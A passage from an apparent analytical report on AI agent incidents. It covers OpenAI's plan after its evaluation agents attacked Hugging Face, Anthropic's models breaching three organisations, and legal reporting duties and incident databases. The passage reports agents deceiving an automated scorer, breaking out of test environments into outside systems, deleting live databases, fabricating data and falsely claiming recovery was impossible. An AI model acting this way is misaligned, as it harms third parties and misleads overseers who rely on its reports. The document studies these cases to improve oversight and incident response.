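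Much of the August plan described work still to be done. OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" the severity framework and the tools for halting evaluations, but gave no dates or named owners. Some items have since advanced. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Monitoring every internal workload connected to tools was a goal in August, and by 18 November OpenAI described it as done, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Mowshowitz credits the plan with some good practical measures but thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly practical.

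The plan does not address one possible cause, the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. Some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that removing them would reduce the behaviour, but it is only a correlation. OpenAI could test it by running the evaluation in a secure copy with and without those tasks, keeping everything else the same.

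OpenAI compared some safeguards with a baseline. With the instructions and scaffolding from its Codex product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level, though "could fall" may describe the best result. The company calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs.

### Would the alarm have come a day earlier?

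OpenAI also writes that its present system for monitoring reasoning traces, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. The 30-minute target for notification and another 30 minutes for the decision would have left ample time to stop the runs.

The claim is plausible. OpenAI found that the models wrote very openly in their traces about trying to deceive the automated scorer, which a monitor can detect. But the company says that hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, and a detector refined after an incident should do well on that incident. OpenAI also gives no count of false alarms, so it is unclear whether the monitor would flag harmless runs too.

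No outsider has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not cover its claims or the planned fixes. Their own experience is a reason for caution. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as finding the AI analysis of the logs "often missing key details" and overconfident. This finding weakens OpenAI's claim but does not refute it, because reconstructing a huge incident is harder than flagging one suspicious step. Kahn would rely more on access controls and network monitoring, since companies guard against dishonest employees without knowing what they are thinking.

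An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the breach, and the run continued. The pause rule may therefore matter more than the better monitor. To test the monitor, OpenAI could freeze its settings, run it on incidents not used to develop it, mixed with thousands of ordinary sessions, and publish the missed cases and false alarms. To test the pause rule, it could page the on-call staff with a realistic case at night and measure how long they take to pause the run.

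### A corrective action that can be checked

Every corrective action should include such a test from the start. In the hypothetical web shop, where an agent deleted real orders with a key that belonged to the payment service, a manager might write the action as "improve the agent's handling of deletions". Nobody could show that this was finished. The table gives a version that someone else can check.

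| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Give the agent a new key that can read orders in the live database but not delete them, and move the payment service's key out of its reach |
| Owner | The head of operations, by name |
| Date | 26 November 2026 |
| Test of the limit | A script tries to delete an order with every key the agent can read, and the database refuses each time |
| Test of the agent | In 30 runs of the rebuilt incident, the shop loses no real orders |
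| Test of usefulness | The agent still deletes old orders from the test database |
| Rerun | At each new model version, and after any change to the scaffolding, tools or keys |
| If a test fails | The action reopens, and the agent loses access to the database until it passes |

The owner should be one person with the authority to make the change, because members of a team can easily assume that somebody else is doing it. A colleague should run the tests, since the owner has a reason to want the item closed. The usefulness test is needed because an agent that refuses all work would pass the other two.

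A few months without another incident is poor evidence that a fix worked. If such a deletion happens about once a year on average, there is a 78% chance of going three months without one even if nothing is fixed.

The number of test runs should depend on the kind of fix. If the fix makes the database refuse the action, the result doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so a few scripted attempts are enough if they cover every key and every route to the data. A warning or a new instruction works only if the model follows it, and testing it takes more runs if the original mistake was rare. If the agent made the mistake in half of its runs before the fix, the chance of five clean runs by luck is about 3%. If it made the mistake in one run in ten, getting that chance below 5% takes 29 clean runs.

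A new model can break a fix that depended on the old model's behaviour, or make it unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. Running one model through all the replications costs between $0.54 and $47, so cost is no reason to skip rerunning them when the model changes. The owner should save each result with the model's dated version, so that a later failure can be traced to a particular change.

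Tests based on famous incidents may become less informative as models learn about those incidents from the public record. When Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, they identified the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases. Those 12 led to harm about as often as the rest, so recognition doesn't seem to have distorted the results so far. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the rebuilt versions of its own incidents private.

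## Whom to notify, when, and what to say

Legal deadlines may be running while investigators are still testing possible causes. Most start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the shortest is 24 hours. As of December 2026, AI-specific laws don't cover most ordinary agent incidents, so older rules on data breaches and cybersecurity often apply first.

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

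Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these limits:

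| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| Serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

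If the provider establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one sooner, it has to report sooner. It may send an incomplete report first. It also has to tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later search for causes.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts configuration changes and modified log files among such alterations. Read broadly, that could include revoking an agent's key. A provider should still revoke the key at once, because people may be in danger. If it can save a copy of the configuration without delaying the revocation, it should do that first. It should also call the authority the same day.

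The draft also narrows what counts as a serious incident. Harm to property qualifies if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure can be irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. Whether a deletion is reportable can therefore depend on having a working backup. If the company still doesn't know after two days whether the backup works, it should send an initial report.

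A business that uses a high-risk system must inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the business takes over the provider's duties. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that gives the AI Act's new dates.

Those dates come from the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that also postponed the Act's logging rules. It seems to postpone incident reporting too, but indirectly. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed part and, like the logging rules, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, Article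 73 appears to have no systems to apply to. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed duties when lawmakers reached their provisional deal.

The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and not have to file reports until it significantly changed the product's design.

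### The duty on developers of the largest models

Article 55 imposes a separate duty, which the National Law Review confirms has not been delayed. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Because this duty depends on the model rather than its use, it can cover a coding agent that would never count as high-risk.

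The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines in days where the Act does not. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, commit to an initial report within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also commit to updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act.

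Article 55 applies to the company that develops the model. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database, only used someone else's model, so it would not have had to report the incident under this article. The developer may never hear about such a case unless the customer complains.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

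- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

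Only the last kind requires no harm. The threshold for property damage is far above the damage in a typical agent incident. Even the Lobstar Wilde transfer, which the OECD put at $441,000, would have had to be more than 2,200 times larger to reach it.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under this law if they don't.

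Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives companies only 72 hours to report one. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies must also report when they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only once one definitely has. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

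New York's trigger suits agents better. It can take weeks to establish what thousands of automated actions did, and a company that has to report only what it has "discovered" has little reason to hurry its investigation. The drawback is that some early reports will be wrong.

### Data-breach and cybersecurity law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies of any size. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as disclosure, so an agent can cause a breach by deleting customer records, even if nobody else has seen them. The company has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

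Companies in important sectors such as energy and water also fall under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. Banks and other financial companies must report major computer incidents under a law called DORA. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) has also required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Such flaws could include a prompt injection flaw in an agent that customers install.

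Where another law already requires an equivalent report, the AI Act will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that rations electricity and systematically cuts off poor districts. If the same system caused a blackout by mistake, the operator would report it under the infrastructure rules. One faulty system could therefore be reported to two authorities, and neither would see the whole problem.

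### Four events under these laws

This table applies the rules to four typical events. It treats the high-risk rule as if it were already in force.

| Event | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 | Data-breach and cybersecurity law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database, and a backup restores it two days later | High-risk rule: no, because ordinary coding is not a listed use. Largest models: unlikely, because the harm was reversible | No, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion | If the loss of personal data put people at risk, the company tells the data protection authority within 72 hours |
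| A permission system blocks the same deletion | No | No | No, because the agent compromised nothing |
| A customer-service agent sends 3,000 customers' details to strangers | High-risk rule: no. Largest models: possibly, if the leak seriously breaches fundamental rights; the developer tells the AI Office within 15 days | No | Yes. The company tells the data protection authority within 72 hours, and also the customers if the risk to them is high |
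| A model under test enters another firm's systems | High-risk rule: no. Largest models: probably; the developer tells the AI Office within 5 days under the code, unless testing is exempt | Only if the model's conduct meets one of the four definitions, most plausibly the one on deception; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The firm whose systems the model entered may owe an early warning within 24 hours, or a breach notice within 72 |

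The blocked deletion is not reportable anywhere, and the completed one is reportable only if it affected personal data or an essential service. Lawmakers wrote the AI rules with deaths, discrimination and catastrophes in mind, but agents mostly cause harm by deleting data, spending money or changing settings, and the victim is often the company that chose to use the agent. There is a case for not requiring such a company to report, since it already has a strong reason to prevent another loss, but other customers of the same agent may face the same hazard and won't learn about it if the company keeps quiet.

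In the last row, much of the duty to notify falls on the victim, whose deadlines start only when it notices the incident. The developer should therefore tell the victim first, although under the AI laws the developer's reports go to authorities.

The deadlines also depend on when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. If the rules applied and the deadlines ran from that day, New York's would have fallen on 23 July, the code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI made a public statement before all three dates, but its technical report came weeks after them, so waiting for a complete account before reporting would have meant missing every deadline.

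### Writing the report in stages

The remedy is to report in three stages and mark how certain each entry is. Suppose the web shop whose agent deleted real orders has to notify a data protection authority. Its three reports might contain these entries:

| Field | Initial report, 13 November | Follow-up, 19 November | Final report, 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 12 November, about 02:00 UTC (estimated) | 02:14:07 UTC (known) | No change |
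| Orders lost | About 18,000 (estimated) | 18,204 (known) | 18,204 deleted, 61 of them permanently (known) |
| Customers affected | Unknown | About 9,000 (estimated) | 9,312 (known) |
| Cause | Unknown | The agent used the payment service's key (known); why it chose the live database (unknown) | A mislabelled settings file (suspected, and supported by reruns with and without it) |
| Action | Key revoked (known) | Restoration from backup under way (known) | New key cannot delete orders, and the fix has passed its tests (known) |

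The initial report should describe what the agent did without speculating about why it did it. "The agent ran a delete command on the live database" is safer than "the agent ignored its instructions", which the investigation may later disprove. The report should also include steps customers can take to protect themselves and the date of the next update.

An "unknown" can be more useful than a guess. If the shop had written that no customers were affected, the authority might have closed the case. But people can also use "unknown" to avoid embarrassing answers, so each one should name the person finding out and give a date for the answer. Earlier warnings should have a separate field, even if the first entry is only "under review". OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face attack left out the warnings of May and June.

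### What the templates ask for

The legal forms require very different amounts of detail. California's requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, quotes the same four items from New York's law. The list doesn't include the cause, the agent's permissions or the fix. A developer that learns more later may amend its California report but doesn't have to.

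Sidhu and colleagues compare three longer frameworks: the Commission's, the OECD's 29 criteria (2025) and a 2025 proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | How people were using it, its autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
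| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes left to the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, and type, such as misuse, human error or excessive reliance on the system | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Core types and severity | Core types and severity | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |
| The people affected | Users | Also groups such as children, businesses and trade unions | Affected people and organisations |

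The Commission has published a draft template for high-risk systems and another for the largest general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues cite the general-purpose template for its fields, although a serial number field would suit a medical device better than a model that runs in the cloud.

For agents, the OECD's questions about autonomy and interacting systems are the most useful, since the harm often comes from a connection between the agent and something else. The Commission's staged approach to causes is better than requiring a category immediately, because a category chosen on the second day may be wrong, and any statistics based on it would be wrong too.

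Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template. The authority gives each incident an identifier that links the initial, follow-up and final reports. Reporters mark dates, the number of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. They describe observable behaviour first and suspected contributing factors in a later part. The template defines the end date, which the Commission does not define, as the date the system returned to normal functioning.

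The template is the best of these for an uncertain first report, but it needs changes for agents. Its list of harm types has no entry for lost data, so the Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions would at least partly fall under "other". Its list of intended uses has no entry for writing software. It covers autonomy and connected tools but has no separate field for credentials, reach, or whether someone could reverse the action. Adding these would let an analyst count, for example, how many deletions involved a key that the task didn't require.

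### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Public disclosure has often gone further than the law clearly requires. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own records of 141,006 evaluation runs for similar cases. It announced on 30 July 2026 that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that none of the three had noticed.

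Irregular, an outside company, was conducting the tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic said that the models were pursuing their assigned task and, in most cases, mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, while the newest one stopped.

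The headline word "escaped" should be used carefully. Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reports that Anthropic distinguished its own case, in which models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, from OpenAI's, in which models broke out by exploiting an unknown flaw. The distinction matters for the remedy but makes little difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

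The review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000. This is not a rate for agents in general, since many of those runs may have had no route to the internet. More importantly, Anthropic found the incidents only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. It found all three within about nine days of that disclosure, which is good evidence that disclosure helps.

OpenAI's first account was less detailed. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reaction three days later. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former OpenAI board member, asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, wanted a transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The statement was adequate as an initial report, but it would have drawn less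 criticism if it had listed the open questions and given a date for the next update.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further incidents, six of them new by Fried and Sabin's count. The disclosures included a leak of users' images and an agent's access to Australian government health portals, which the Australian government is investigating. Neither would clearly qualify as a critical safety incident in California, because nothing suggests deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the law requires. Data protection law covers the images if they show identifiable people. Without voluntary disclosure, outsiders might have heard of the cases only from the people affected.

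On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and developers might test less if they had to treat every failed experiment as a regulated event.

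One argument against applying the exclusion is that it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend to test on real companies, so it is debatable whether that phrase fits. A stronger argument is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, was already publicly available. But nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. If the exclusion covers that model, the law would apply to only a small part of the attack.

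### Should near misses be reportable?

In their CSET proposal, Dixon and Frase favour mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses, mainly because it gives early warning. A regulator that sees forty reports of blocked deletions from one product could warn the product's customers before a deletion succeeds. Sidhu and colleagues add a second reason from the literature, which is that harms can be severe in total even if each looks trivial.

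The main objection to reporting every refused command is the burden. Suppose a company's permission system refuses 20 agent commands a day. That makes 7,300 a year, and at half an hour per report the paperwork would occupy two full-time employees. The authority would also have to read the reports, and it could miss serious ones among them. A company could also reduce its paperwork by loosening permissions so that the system refused fewer commands, which would be dangerous.

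Mandatory reporting would also not catch warnings that nobody recognises. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's run continue after the 27 June alert might just as easily have decided that the alert was not a near miss, and so not reported it.

A two-part rule would keep most of the benefit. Companies would send periodic totals of blocked actions by type, which software can count, to show trends. They would write a full report only when an action got past every built-in safeguard and something else, such as luck or an alert engineer, prevented serious harm. The totals would not be comparable between companies unless the authority defined what counts as one blocked action, since an agent may retry the same command ten times.

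### Why companies keep quiet

There are sometimes good reasons to keep an incident report confidential, since it may reveal an unfixed flaw, personal data or a trade secret. California therefore exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, though CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may be redacted. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised yearly summary. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the summary will have to be vague to avoid identifying the companies, and engineers elsewhere will learn little from it. New York's law gives wider access to reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

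Fear of lawsuits is another reason. Companies often have a lawyer commission the investigation, because legal privilege can keep communications with lawyers out of court. Supporters argue that staff speak more frankly under this protection. But Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from recommending improvements. Lawyers also often limit who may see the findings, so the engineers who need them most may never read them.

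Privilege isn't certain protection either. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. A sensible arrangement is to keep a factual document with the timeline, causes and fixes for engineers and regulators, and a separate one with the lawyers' advice on liability. The factual document may still help someone sue the company, but hiding the causes of an incident from the company's own engineers risks a second incident and a worse lawsuit.

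Individuals also have reasons to stay silent. An engineer who approved a deletion may expect to lose their job for admitting it. California prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone on an ordinary product team who notices that an agent can delete customers' backups would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

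### Independent investigators

Aviation partly separates learning from blame by giving investigations to a body that doesn't punish anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents independently of the aviation regulator, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2017.

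The closest American precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The board had no power to compel companies to hand over evidence. A board for AI incidents would need that power, and a legal basis that a new administration could not remove so easily.

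The EU's amendment lets the AI Office order companies whose AI systems it supervises directly to give access to those systems and retain documents. The office can also appoint independent experts to help. These powers are useful when logs expire after 30 days. But the AI Office also imposes fines, so a company under investigation has reason to volunteer as little as possible.

For now, outside investigators usually work on the company's terms. OpenAI, for example, excluded its own response from the review by METR and Redwood Research. An independent board could have asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June.

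Such a board would be expensive, would compete with AI companies for scarce experts, and could not investigate every deleted database. It would make the most sense for the few incidents that involve several organisations, where each has part of the evidence and a reason to blame the others.

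## What incident databases record and what they miss

Most agent incidents do not legally have to be reported, so anyone who wants to learn from them relies mainly on public databases. These databases are useful for finding cases but much less useful for identifying causes, because few of the facts an investigator needs become public. They also cannot show how often agents do harm.

### The main collections

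The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. The database encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies. The American university VCU (2025) put the total at more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025. By September 2026 the numbering had reached at least 1671, which is the number of a July deletion listed on the database's *AI agent system users* page.

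The AI Incident Database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. Its leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors and 93 from the next named person. Agents are a small part of the collection. The database's round-up for February to April 2026 lists seven failures of agents and similar software in ordinary work. The MIT AI Risk Repository attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images.

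The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects news articles, groups those about the same event, and adds a summary and labels for the harm, the industry and the people affected. The website Globaia puts its size at over 14,000 entries. The OECD describes it as a "media discourse monitor", so its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats changes in the data as changes in press coverage.

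Four other collections are relevant to agents. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a hand-curated repository that also covers public disputes. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records flaws in models and datasets, whether or not they have harmed anyone. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* labels entries from the AI Incident Database instead of gathering its own. The newest, the Agent Incident Registry, is the only one that requires details specific to agents.

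| Collection | Where entries come from | What qualifies | What it records about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors, mostly using news | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Optional labels |
| OECD monitor | Automated news collection | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | A machine-written explanation, with no separate fields for how the failure happened |
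| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions | A public event that causes or could cause harm, or a controversy | Details of the system and its governance |
| AVID | Researchers and other contributors | A flaw in a model, dataset or system | Type of flaw and stage of development |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | AI Incident Database | Same as its source | Whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose |
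| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records | A disclosed event involving an agent, with a source and a quotation | Who acted, how independently, what started it and which safeguards existed |

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe how they built the last of these. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show how often two people would agree independently. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

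### The Replit deletion in two databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both have an entry on the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. The entries record that the deletion happened, but they would not help an engineer prevent another one.

| Question | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Reportedly deleted the live database during a code freeze, produced fake data and wrongly said that rollback was impossible | Deleted the live database and fabricated data |
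| Did the owner recover the data? | Implied, since the false statement "delayed" recovery | No, "permanent data loss" (wrong) |
| Whom did it harm? | SaaStr, Lemkin, users of the database and developers who use Replit | Businesses |
| What kind of failure was it? | "Lack of capability or robustness", unintentional (machine labels) | Malfunction |
| Which model and version? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
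| Which command and credential? | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Why could the agent reach live data? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The last row matters most because the shared database was the hazard that Replit later removed. The records also omit whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's input when the agent acted. The Agent Incident Registry classes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several important commands without approval for each one but was still working on a task from its user.

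The AI Incident Database also suggests similar incidents. Its editors chose the Gemini deletion, which is a good match. The automatic suggestions, based on similar text, include a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. For now, an investigator looking for similar cases will do better with the editors' links.

### Why causes are missing

Adding more fields would not solve this problem on its own. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for the tools an agent could use, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the source doesn't show whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information to analyse agents' authority, the size of financial losses or whether anyone could reverse the action.

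These facts are in activity logs, which companies rarely publish. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out reasoning traces and browser histories. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the rebuilds that at first produced no harm lacked a product detail omitted from the public report. In several cases, that detail was that the product automatically displayed images in the agent's reply, which let an attacker receive stolen data without a click. Readers of those reports would have known that data leaked but not how to stop it.

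Incident databases rely on published material, so what gets published also determines which incidents they include. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of the 336 registry records in which an agent built on a generative model acted. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336, but the share rises to 31% when records from that website are excluded and to 40% when records from the ten largest sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may have missed incidents that only the local press covered.

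### Few near misses

Near misses hardly appear in these collections. Of the registry's 92 failures that had no attacker, 87 (95%) caused real harm. Agents' mistakes are unlikely to cause harm that often, so the share is high mostly because people don't publish mistakes they caught in time.

The OECD's hazard entries are no substitute for records of near misses, because some of them only record company announcements. The OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) is classified as a hazard, but it reports that a start-up raised $6 million to build a product that blocks harmful actions. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), also a hazard entry, reports a security company's warning about future attacks. Both fit a broad reading of "could plausibly lead to an incident", but no agent acted in either case.

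### Several taxonomies for one database

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents. The AI Incident Database offers several, because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same case differently:

- CSET's taxonomy classifies the harm and separates tangible damage, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm.
- The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed.
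- MIT's causal taxonomy covers who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose.
- MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions.

Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety of taxonomies useful because each answers different questions, but they write that, in practice, none covers the full database. MIT's tracker is a partial exception, because a language-model pipeline from the company Arcola AI has labelled every incident with both MIT taxonomies. Nobody has done the same by hand, so totals for the whole database depend on machine labels. The tracker also classifies 35% of incidents as "high risk" under the EU AI Act, but this is a model's estimate from press reports and has no legal force.

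These categories are too broad for agents. A deleted database, a wrong payment and a crashed website could all count as "lack of capability or robustness". The Agent Incident Registry instead uses a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The risks include unsafe use of a legitimate tool and abuse of credentials. A record can have several labels, and the 451 records within the list's scope have 2.14 on average. This suits incidents with several contributing factors, but the totals for the ten risks add up to far more than the number of incidents.

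### No common way of counting

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers all these reports in one entry. Incident 1671 in the AI Incident Database covers a single deletion, from the investor Matt Shumer's Mac. Under that database's rules, later cases with the same cause, harm and system would count as "variants" of the first and would not get their own numbers. The Agent Incident Registry also gives a whole campaign one record, however many people it affected.

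Each rule makes sense, but they differ, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as unsolved. Suppose a faulty update makes agents at 500 companies each delete a folder. An engineer would count one fault, while an insurer would count 500 losses. A database could serve both by keeping one record for the fault and a separate count of the people or companies affected.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not give a rate. The number of records depends on three things:

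recorded incidents = uses × chance of harm per use × share of harmful cases recorded

Suppose one vendor's agents ran 100 million tasks and appear in 50 records, while another's ran 5 million and appear in 10. The first vendor has five times as many records but only a quarter as many per task. If journalists also report a larger share of the first vendor's failures, its true failure rate is even lower relative to the second's. The databases don't show how many tasks agents ran or what share of incidents was recorded, and vendors rarely publish their task counts. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) therefore warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

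### How accurate the records are

Wang and colleagues checked each of their 253 records against the most detailed source available, such as a company's postmortem or a security advisory.

| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Still unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

AI agents collected these records from the web, so the shares are not error rates for the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. AI models also did most of the checking. "Confirmed" means only that the record agreed with the better source, and a company's own postmortem can be wrong or leave things out.

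Subject to those limits, the result suggests that the records are fairly reliable for learning what kinds of incident occur, because very few described something that had not happened. They are less reliable for adding up losses. Nearly a third had at least one wrong detail, and one wrong figure can distort a total if a few large losses dominate it.

Databases also disagree about what happened in an incident. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), Summer Yue's agent deleted hundreds of her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the agent only as having "attempted" to delete emails. That entry was created on 18 June, almost four months after the event.

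A monitor that relies on early news reports will often record a loss but miss the recovery, unless it updates old entries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, three days after the deletion, and reports "significant data loss". Crane confirmed the same day that the data was back, according to Euronews (2026), but the OECD's summary doesn't mention the recovery.

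### The Swedish television season

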